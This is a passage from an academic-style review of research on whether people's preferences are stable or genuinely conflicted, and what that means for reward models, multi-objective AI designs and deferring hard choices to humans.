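Asking the same question repeatedly can separate those two possibilities. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analyzed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. The patients were again hypothetical, and participants always had to pick one. Six cases appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

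In the larger study, people almost never changed their answers to easy cases. In the three controversial cases, between 12% and 14% of answers went against the person's own more frequent choice. Individuals ranged from complete consistency to an even split. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. After each choice they had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

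In one controversial case, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Participants chose A 53% of the time, so two different people would disagree about 50% of the time. The spread of individual consistency implies that the same person, asked twice, gave different answers about 20% of the time. Doubling the difference between these two rates, as in Saravanan and colleagues' method, gives a τ of roughly 0.6. Most of the near-even split came from lasting differences between people, which a model with several reward functions can represent. Gaps, wavering and lapses could each account for part of the 20% inconsistency within a person.

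But consistent answers do not prove that a person had a preference. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people as they made similar choices. Several settled difficult cases by a single prominent feature. One, after calling a case really difficult, explained that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Someone who always breaks ties this way will appear to have a preference when the question is repeated.

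Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. The researchers acknowledge that these people might be indifferent between the patients. Someone who is torn and alternates between the patients would also get close scores, because the researchers fitted the scores to each person's choices, including some of the alternating ones.

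Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided that circularity in a larger follow-up by estimating difficulty only from cases that did not repeat. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient now had eight features. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so more often when the features favored different patients, when their scores for the patients were close, and when they relied on more features.

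Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they grew tired or because they worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects what people value, but the choices are the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even long records of choices don't show why people change, and that researchers also need to collect reasons.

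### Telling a gap from uncertainty

An experimenter could combine these methods to find people who answer "don't know" on several days, notice a small improvement to one option, and still cannot rank the options. As far as behavior can show, such people neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. The experimenter would have to treat "don't know" and "flip a coin" as separate answers, since people also choose a coin flip for fairness.

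Uncertainty is harder to rule out than indifference. In one experiment that Nielsen and Rigotti review, 35% of people paid a small amount to postpone choosing between headsets. Indifference would not explain this, because someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting. But people may pay to wait because they expect to learn more about the headsets or to think more clearly later. Giving them all the relevant facts and plenty of time would remove some of this uncertainty, but not the kind an epistemicist has in mind, which is ignorance about value itself.

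Incomparability and parity are even harder to tell apart, because both predict the same hesitation. In Chang's theory, people who commit to an option create a reason to stick with it, so an experimenter might look for people who were torn at first and consistent afterward. But someone who thinks the options are incomparable could also stick with her first choice, out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching back and forth.

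## Records of annotators who contradict themselves

Experimenters can deliberately repeat a question or offer a "don't know" button. Datasets used for reward models seldom contain either, but a few contain accidental near-repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who had given similar items very different scores. They argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine those preferences.

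### Finding similar pairs

One dataset is PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations on which LoRe had mixed results. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants choose their own topics and rate each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds some noise to each person's ratings. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100.

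Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
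|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

For the last row, they calculated the share of each annotator's pairs that was inconsistent and took the median. They conclude that a typical PRISM annotator contradicted herself on more than half of the similar prompts she rated.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the PRISM median seems to come from a much larger set of pairs. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs above the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. But 26,673 of the participants' 27,172 messages were unique, leaving only about 500 repeats. Most of those pairs must therefore contain two different responses to a single message, and someone who scores a good answer above a bad one has not contradicted herself. Even among the 136 inconsistent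 pairs in the table, only 65 had identical responses.

The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. An annotator who scored the worse request much higher had made a sensible distinction, and the researchers' breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings were cases of this kind.

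The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, annotators rated the first request about 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app is stronger evidence, because their average scores were nearly the same, 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

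### Different scores for identical content

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the same person gave the same response, from the same model to the same message, two scores that differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
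| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

The term "non-attitude" goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

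Ratings alone cannot distinguish these two classes, so Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at the content. They asked whether the response was clearly good or bad, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as a sign that the classes are meaningful, but it partly results from their method, because they based the classification partly on the type of content.

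The constructed preferences come closest to a conflict between values. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and both judgments are reasonable. If the annotator thought first of fairness on one occasion and of frankness on the other, she would resemble someone who is drawn to honesty one day and kindness the next. However, only three of the 14 cases involved ethical, political or moral content. In one of the others, a user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and received advice on writing a cookbook, which the annotator scored 100 on one occasion and 50 on the other. Two scores for a single response also cannot show a preferential gap, because a gap is a relation between two options.

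The 14 cases also do not show how common such conflicts are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they do not report how many identical pairs received similar scores. So 14 out of 44 is a share of the contradictions they selected, not of annotators or ratings. One person can account for several cases, since three different scores for "Hello" make three pairs.

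People may have given these conflicting scores at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, and these could be identical. One of the non-attitudes is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which evidently comes from the middle of a conversation, so the annotator probably had both copies of the reply on the screen when she scored them 100 and 50. A change in her priorities is unlikely to explain the difference. She may have left one slider in the middle, since a score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers describe.

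Whether an annotator's answers are stable doesn't show whether her values are incommensurable. Someone can score the same greeting 10 and later 100 without any conflict between values. Someone whose values have no common measure may still answer the same way every time, either because one option is clearly better or because she always breaks ties by the same rule, as some people did when choosing between kidney patients.

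### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

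inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of her ratings picked at random.

The ratio measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different requests, not whether she changes her mind about the same one. An annotator who scores every request about privacy near 80 gets a low ratio, while one who gives a harmless privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 gets a high one. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that range from benign to harmful, so the second annotator may just be judging case by case.

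To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some of the 17 flips might have happened after removing any half of the annotators, because PluriHarms is weighted toward borderline requests, and the researchers report no comparison with a random half.

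The more consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Using only their ratings would raise the overall average by about half that amount and let the stricter annotators decide what counts as harmful. This raises a question of fairness between people as well as data quality, since the permissive annotators may have well-considered reasons for their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

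### Consequences for personalization

A personalized reward model is useful only if the person has a preference for it to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to treat the four classes differently. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, correct the form or instructions that cause measurement errors, and personalize only on preferences that pass stability tests. For constructed preferences, they suggest asking about each criterion separately. This advice conflicts with the method of Cai and colleagues, who give extra weight to people whose choices their model predicts poorly.

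A basic check for self-contradiction would be cheap. If a project pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The researchers recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answer.

The torn annotator does not clearly fit any of the four classes. Her values are settled, but she has no ranking of the two responses. If she alternates between them, a developer who follows this advice might discard her answers as noise, which would lose the conflict as completely as averaging does. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend offering an "unsure" option and recording how often people use it, which would preserve more of what she thinks.

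Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. This variation does not rule out inattention, since people may pay less attention to a trivial exchange such as a greeting. One would expect scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same "Hello" from someone who had stopped reading. The response times in the kidney experiments are better evidence against inattention.

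Another objection is that richer noise models could account for the contradictions, for instance by giving each annotator her own error rate and each item its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that a single scale of noise would hide the differences between their four classes. This seems right, because a developer should discard an answer with no preference behind it, while an answer that depends on wording is still some evidence of what the person cares about. They also argue that ordinary noise models cannot easily handle errors that lean toward permissive judgments. That argument is weaker because it relies on the ratio above, which may reflect case-by-case judgment, and because a model could represent a permissive annotator by giving her scores a lower baseline.

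### Disagreement between annotators

Most studies of annotation records compare different people instead of one person's repeated answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses. They set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

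The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear requests appeared in about a fifth of each sample, and errors in the responses appeared in 14% and 24%, respectively. Conflicts over whether or how to refuse a request were common only in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes.

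Standard reward models did not detect this disagreement. When a pair that strongly divided annotators was set beside one on which they agreed, the gap between a Bradley-Terry model's scores identified the divisive pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best models that predicted a distribution of scores identified it 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

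Zhang and colleagues do not report asking anyone the same question twice, so we can't tell whether an annotator who picked the longer response always likes detail or just wanted it that day.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when their first preference had been slight. Some of the changed answers may only have moved to the option "about the same". But if people are this changeable, part of the disagreement in MultiPref might have appeared even if one person had given all four judgments. The paper's models were then tested only on strong preferences, which excluded the comparisons where annotators were most likely to be torn.

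### People who use the scale differently

Two annotators can also prefer the same response but give different scores. For example, one might give a poor response 60 and a good one 70, while the other gives them 20 and 90.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a slope and an offset for each person:

predicted rating = slope × reward model's score + offset.

The slope measures how widely an annotator spreads her ratings, and the offset measures how high or low they start. Estimates based on only a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each annotator's slope and offset toward the group average, more strongly when her estimates are less certain.

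This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on PRISM, or 8.6%, and by 9.7% on PluriHarms. The share of pairs in which the model ranked the preferred response higher stayed at 68.3% on PRISM, because an offset and a positive slope don't change the order of a person's scores. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so that part came from learning how high each person's ratings tend to be, not what they like.

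A fixed slope and offset cannot explain why one person gives identical responses different scores, unless her use of the scale drifts. But they could affect the harm verdicts in PluriHarms. Two people may agree about which requests are worse, yet their scores may fall on opposite sides of a cutoff of 50 because one of them gives lower scores overall.

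## Proposed AI designs that represent conflict among one person's values

A personalized reward model gives each response a single score, even if it corrects for how a person uses a rating scale. Some researchers have proposed designs without this restriction, most of which start by scoring each value separately.

### Separate scores for separate values

A multi-objective reward model might give a blunt response separate scores of 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, rather than one combined score. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) call such a list of scores a vector reward. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, they review how developers can use these models for pluralistic alignment.

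To train a system on vector rewards, developers usually choose a rule that turns each vector into one number. If they know the right rule in advance, they can train a single policy, or way of behaving. If they don't know the rule or expect it to change, they can train a set of policies, each best under a different version of the rule, and choose among them when the system is in use. A patient who changed her mind about how much bad news she wanted could then get a different policy without the system being retrained.

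The simplest rule for combining the scores of two values is a weighted sum. Other rules can express aims that a weighted sum cannot, such as letting neither value fall too low, but developers have to apply them to the whole conversation rather than to each answer. Suppose the rule takes the lower of the two values' totals. A conversation with one blunt answer (8 on the first value, 2 on the second) and one comforting answer (2 and 8) totals 10 on each value, so it scores 10. A conversation with two vague answers (4 and 4 each) scores 8. If the developer instead applied the rule to each answer and added the results, the first conversation would score only 4 and the second would still score 8.

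Developers have already used several scores to train language models. Vamplew and colleagues describe one project that combined separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness in a weighted sum, and another that scored 19 qualities, including honesty and safety, and set the trade-off among them according to context. A third project trained one copy of a language model for each objective, then averaged the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wanted. Averaging avoids the need to train a separate model for every trade-off, which may be impractical when the model is very large.

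Separate scores preserve part of what a choice gives up. After a blunt answer, they still show a 2 for kindness where an 8 was available, so the chatbot could follow up with comfort. A single total of 5 would not show this. One system that Vamplew and colleagues describe watches how a person reacts to each of its actions. If the person seems displeased, it apologizes, updates its model of their preferences and switches to a different policy. But a patient can be upset by an honest answer and still be glad she got it. This system would treat her distress as evidence that it had misjudged her priorities.

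The entries in a vector can also stand for people instead of values. Vamplew and colleagues propose a framework that separates conflict within a person from conflict between people. Each person has her own rule for combining the scores on shared values, and a second rule combines the results across people, for example by giving more weight to those who are worse off. In 2024 they knew of no system that did this. The framework would let developers handle fairness between Nora and Omar separately from how each of them weighs honesty against kindness. It would not represent the torn annotator's gap, though, because each person's rule still produces a single number. Most existing algorithms are also efficient only for a small number of objectives, typically two to four, while one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic values.

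### Why weighted sums and frontiers miss the gap

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell when two options are unranked, which he calls the "identification problem". He examines the two standard ways of using separate scores.

Scalarization fails because it gives each option a single number. A self-driving car, for instance, typically picks the path with the lowest total penalty, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible judgment about who should bear which risks.

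The other approach, Pareto optimization, keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Wang's example is a project that simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sending organs farther gives the sickest patients better access, but it lengthens transport and raises costs. The researchers ruled out the policies that did worse than another on every objective and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

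Wang does not object to using a frontier this way, but he complains that neither the frontier nor any later step in the usual procedure shows which of the remaining choices are hard. His example of an easy choice that a frontier leaves open is the one between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

A frontier also does not distinguish a gap from indifference. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both are on the frontier, because each contains more of one fruit. If one shopper always counts an apple as worth 1.5 oranges, both bundles are worth 8.5 oranges to her. She is indifferent, and adding half an orange to the first bundle would make her prefer it. Another shopper thinks an apple could reasonably be worth anything from one to two oranges. His frontier is the same as hers, but the extra half orange would not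 help him choose, because the original first bundle is worth between 7 and 10 oranges to him and the second between 8 and 9.

Measuring how unsure an agent is doesn't show why it is unsure. Engineers often use entropy, which is highest when an agent gives every option the same probability. The agent might do this because the options are unranked, because they are equally good, or because it lacks information, and the entropy would be the same in each case.

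Wang gives several reasons why an agent should recognize hard choices. The weakest is that we may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as we would suspect that something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had chosen between his mother and the Free French without difficulty. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without asking it to recognize hard ones. A better reason is that many alignment strategies need a set of weights to aim for, and for some values no precise set is correct.

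### An ensemble that needs unanimous agreement

Wang's proposed solution turns Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings into a design for an agent:

1. Developers build several reward models that score the same values but weigh them slightly differently. Each weighting is one that a person could reasonably adopt.
2. Every model scores the available options.
3. If all the models score one option highest, the agent prefers it.
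4. If all the models score the options equally, the agent is indifferent.
5. If the models favor different options, the agent has no preference and flags the choice as hard.

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models used together, usually by having them vote to make a prediction more accurate. In this design, the agent prefers one response to another only if all the models agree. With the torn annotator's two weightings, the agent would prefer the slightly improved blunt response, A+, to the original, A, but would flag a comparison of either one with the comforting response, B, so it passes the small-improvement test.

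Wang insists that the design differs from a standard way of handling uncertainty about weights, though the two look much alike. Suppose every expert in ethics were completely certain that several weightings of honesty and kindness are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. An agent would have nothing left to find out, and some choices would still be hard. If the weights were merely unknown, enough evidence should narrow them to a single point, whereas evidence about a range of permissible weights can only show more exactly where the range begins and ends.

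The two views can also lead to different actions. Robust optimization, a common method for handling unknown weights, picks the option with the best worst-case score. Across the annotator's two weightings, A and B each have a lowest score of 4.4, while A+ has a lowest score of 4.6. The method would therefore treat A and B as tied and choose A+ over B, as someone indifferent between A and B would.

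Wang also contrasts the continuous range of weights in robust optimization with the ensemble's separate, precise weightings. The difference can matter when the agent chooses among three responses, though not when it chooses between two. Suppose the chatbot also has a frank but gentle response that scores 5.2 for both honesty and kindness. It comes second under both of the annotator's weightings, behind B under one and A under the other. An agent that considered only the response each of its models ranks first would drop it, even though it comes first under a weight of 0.5, which the annotator would also accept. To ensure that the agent keeps the best compromise, developers would have to include enough intermediate weightings or compare responses in pairs.

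The developers would also have to decide how wide the range of weights should be. Consider a blunter response that scores 10 for honesty and 2 for kindness. With honesty weighted anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the ensemble would leave it and B unranked. If the developers allowed only 0.45 to 0.55, it would be clearly better than B. The ensemble would flag easy choices as hard if the range were too wide and miss hard ones if it were too narrow. Wang does not say how to find the right range for a given person.

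He presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. In principle, it preserves the gap, and developers could see which trade-off the models disagree about. But it does not contain a person's reasons for taking both sides seriously.

### Learning several utilities from choices

Benavoli and colleagues offer a way to learn such a set from data, provided that people can decline to choose. They simulated a person with two hidden utility functions choosing from small sets of options. She rejected an option only if another was better on both functions. For example, she rejected an option that scored 7.25 and 1.79 in favor of one that scored 9.47 and 3.05. When the choice was between 9.47 and 3.05 and 9.1 and 8.88, she kept both options because each was better on one function.

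Their software used 100 such choices among 60 options to recover two functions that explained her choices. It could not recover the original units, because stretching either function without changing how it ranks the options leads to the same choices. The result shows that software can learn two utilities at once when someone follows the assumed rule exactly. Real people might also keep both options because they find them equally good or don't care.

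Benavoli and colleagues then ask what happens if the same person has to pick one option. They suppose that she weighs her two utilities slightly differently each time, with weights that vary around an average. If d₁ and d₂ are A's leads over B on the two utilities, and d is A's lead when she uses her average weights, then

P(A chosen over B) ≈ Φ(d / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where τ measures how much her weights vary and Φ is the standard normal probability from the bell-curve reward model. The denominator acts as noise, and it grows when the two utilities pull in opposite directions.

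Suppose the torn annotator's weight on honesty averages 0.5 and τ is 0.1. A+ then scores 0.25 higher than both A and B on average. A+ is 6.5 points more honest than B and 6 points less kind, so the noise is 0.1 × 12.5 = 1.25, and she chooses A+ over B about 58% of the time. A+ is only half a point more honest than A and equally kind, so the noise is 0.05, and she chooses A+ over A almost every time. The Bradley-Terry formula gave 56% for both comparisons.

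If people do choose in this way, even forced choices reflect inner conflict, because they are less consistent when values conflict than when one response is slightly better on every value. A developer could look for this pattern by comparing the two kinds of pairs, but would also need repeated answers from each person to tell whether anyone was conflicted. A group of people with fixed weights would produce the same percentages if their weights differed from person to person in the same way that one conflicted person's weights vary from choice to choice.

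Benavoli and colleagues distinguish the torn annotator from someone who has a single utility but cannot tell close options apart. A developer could represent the second person with a simple rule that flags any choice in which the two scores are within, say, 0.5 of each other. For the torn annotator, that rule would flag A+ against B, but also A+ against A, which she finds easy.

A robot that has learned several utilities acts on its own only when one action is better on all of them. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a robot to defer to people more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. In their 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept track of its uncertainty sometimes deferred, while one that relied on a single best estimate never did. The simulated person had only one utility, so the results do not show how often a robot would defer to someone whose values conflict.

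### Keeping the reasons

Sets of weights still leave out why someone weighs her values as she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a decision in three stages, which they call "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide".

In the first stage, each value has its own procedure for judging the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many values are too complex to treat as measurable features of a response. Judging whether an answer is helpful, for example, requires working out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer helped them do it.

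The second stage compares these judgments to rank the options. The ranking depends on the context, may come with a justification, and can leave some pairs unranked. If a patient has said that she needs to plan the next few months, honesty might take priority, and the justification would record why. Without such information, the blunt response and the comforting one might stay unranked. Instead of using weights, this stage could require a minimum score for honesty and then choose the kindest response that meets it. With a minimum of 5, that rule would pick the frank but gentle response over both A and B.

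The third stage chooses an action based on the ranking, including any gaps in it.

This model can represent both the gap and the reasons behind each trade-off, so in theory it is the most complete of these proposals. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say in a footnote that it describes how people decide and is not a design for AI systems. An AI system might use it to infer people's values from their decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little, and suggest also using what language models have learned about words like "helpful". The reflective conversations that Blair and colleagues tested are one way to collect the missing reasons, though their final reward reduced those reasons to a yes or no.

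Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Wang replies that this does not avoid hard choices, because the standards for a role can conflict too. A good medical assistant, for example, should be both honest and kind, so it can face the same conflict as the torn annotator. He adds that such methods tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic than learning from many people's choices.

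The first reply is correct, but it doesn't make role-based standards useless. A standard can specify what to do when two duties conflict without ranking them. For example, it might require a medical chatbot to ask how much the patient wants to know before it answers. That would leave the gap in place and let the patient decide. The second reply is weaker because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards, and a large set of forced choices is not very democratic if it misrepresents what people think.

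### Asking a person to decide

Wang lists three ways an agent can respond once it recognizes a hard choice: ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself.

People already supervise machines, for example by approving an action in advance or stopping one they dislike. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should also recognize when options are on a par, and that in those cases "a machine should halt its processing and await human input" (quoted by Wang). The person can then commit to one option, which on Chang's theory creates a new reason in its favor.

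Chang thinks that when options are on a par, that fact never makes a coin toss permissible. In cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, she thinks nothing about how the options compare rules one out. Her argument for human input therefore depends on the torn annotator's two responses being on a par. If they are incomparable instead, her theory would let the machine pick at random. Wang also thinks Chang overstates the case against coin tosses. Someone torn between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday can reasonably toss a coin, even if Sartre's student should not.

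A simpler argument for asking is that the decision belongs to the person whose life it affects. This argument holds whichever explanation of hard choices is correct, and even when the machine has nothing left to learn about the person. Benavoli and colleagues show that when sending messages carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's utility never defers to her, because her answer could not improve the expected result. Even if a robot were equally certain that a patient is torn, there would still be a reason to ask her, because it is her treatment.

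Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project, led by Chang with the roboticist Nick Hawes, to build tools based on this framework. A UK government grant for AI safety research funded it for one year, and the team planned to use simplified "toy" models. In one application, hiring software would apply the employer's criteria and flag any hard choice between candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most in that case, and its answer would shape both the decision and the algorithm's later behavior. The team was also building a prototype app that identifies whether a user's own choice is hard, goes through the values at stake, and asks what the user is willing to commit to. A separate project on military commanders' decisions was at an early stage. *The Parity Model* gives no test results for any of these tools.

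The app and the hiring software raise different issues. Someone who commits to one career over another is mostly accountable to herself, but a committee that commits to valuing experience over potential affects the candidates it rejects. A rejected candidate could fairly object if the committee chose its priorities after seeing who had applied, or if each new commitment changed the standard for the next applicant. Asking a person to decide preserves that person's role in the decision but doesn't protect anyone else's claims.

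*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. If options are on a par, no such number can represent how they compare. Goodman argues that learning the number from people's behavior will not help, because a person may have no settled preference until she chooses.

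The first part of this argument does not apply to vector rewards or to an ensemble that requires unanimous agreement, since neither has to reduce options to one number. Wang criticizes Goodman for considering only two kinds of machine learning and neglecting the general structure of optimization. But these newer designs only detect hard choices, so Goodman could still be right that AI cannot resolve them.

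Goodman argues that AI *should not* resolve such choices, using fairness in hiring as an example. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An algorithm that recommends exactly the qualified applicants gives qualified men and women the same chance, but it recommends twice as many men. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness for algorithms and proved that some of the main ones generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one. He thinks leaving this to AI would be "unconscionable" because the choice settles what matters to us.

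Definitions can be incompatible without being on a par, since one could be better for hiring and another for medical screening. Even if they are on a par, a single designer's commitment seems insufficient, because the definition will govern how other people are treated. The example supports a fair procedure among those affected more than an individual act of will.

### When there is no time to ask

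Wang's main practical objection to asking people is that it is often too slow. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single trip, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause an accident. Automated trading and some medical and military systems have the same problem. He thinks it makes more sense to worry about hard choices where decisions are less frequent and less urgent.

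The objection is weak for a chatbot. When a patient asks about her treatment, the chatbot can ask her one more question before telling her the prognosis. Even for a car, the owner or a regulator could decide some trade-offs in advance, although neither could foresee every situation.

If the agent cannot ask, it could pick at random, which takes little time or effort. Wang thinks this is sometimes inappropriate when the stakes are high, so he considers whether an agent could resolve the choice itself. In his sense, an agent resolves a choice when it comes to prefer one option by deliberating, in a way that changes the agent. Sartre's student might decide through long thought that he is above all a son, whereas a coin toss would tell him what to do without giving him a preference.

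Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its own objectives as people revise theirs, which he calls the "resolution problem". Some systems adjust their reward functions, but they follow learning rules that people designed for the designers' own purposes.

Wang is undecided about whether anyone should build an agent with this ability. Its objectives could drift away from what people want and become harder to interpret, and people may want to make some trade-offs themselves. But picking at random breaks the link between an agent's internal states and what it does. If we ever want to hold an agent accountable for a hard choice, it may have to resolve the choice rather than merely pick. Wang admits that this condition is very uncertain, since most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable.

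A further drawback arises when the conflict is within one person. An agent that resolved the patient's case would form a preference of its own while the patient still had none. The agent would no longer represent her lack of a preference, and she would lose her role in resolving it.

### Training one model on both sides of a conflict

In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that the same person can be cautious in one situation and take risks in another. They developed and tested a method for handling such conflicting preferences, called preference-paired fine-tuning, which trains one language model to follow either of two opposite preferences.

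Each training example contains a scenario x and two instructions, p₊ and p₋, such as "prefers risk" and "avoids risk". Each instruction comes with a suitable answer, y₊ or y₋. Training adjusts the model to minimize

−λ₊ log π(y₊ | x, p₊) − λ₋ log π(y₋ | x, p₋),

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer and the two λ's set how much each side counts. The model therefore learns both answers to the same scenario together.

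The researchers built a dataset of 4,652 dilemmas that set risk-taking against caution, competition against collaboration, immediate against delayed rewards, and intuition against analysis. They told each model which side to take and asked it to pick the matching answer. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over both sides.

| Model | Before training | Standard fine-tuning on one side | Standard fine-tuning on both sides | Paired fine-tuning |
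|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 57–65% | 60% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 77–79% | 87% | 89% |

Training the smallest model on only the first side of each conflict made it worse at the opposite side. It then picked the right answer 85% of the time for the first side and 35% for the opposite one. Including both sides in the data produced most of that model's improvement, and pairing them added another five points. For the two larger models, direct preference optimization on both sides scored within two points of the paired method.

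Wang and colleagues report their highest accuracy, 96.67%, on a second dataset, where standard fine-tuning on both sides reached the same figure. In the abstract, they also claim a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users from a short history. That claim is hard to interpret because 44.76% also appears in the results as the smallest model's accuracy on questions where it had to select every suitable answer.

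The method preserves access to both sides of a conflict, which a model trained on one pooled preference would lose. It doesn't represent a person's indecision between the two sides. In these tests, an instruction always specified which side the model should take, as if the person had already decided. The paper's mathematical argument covers preferences between the two extremes, but the main tests use only the extremes.

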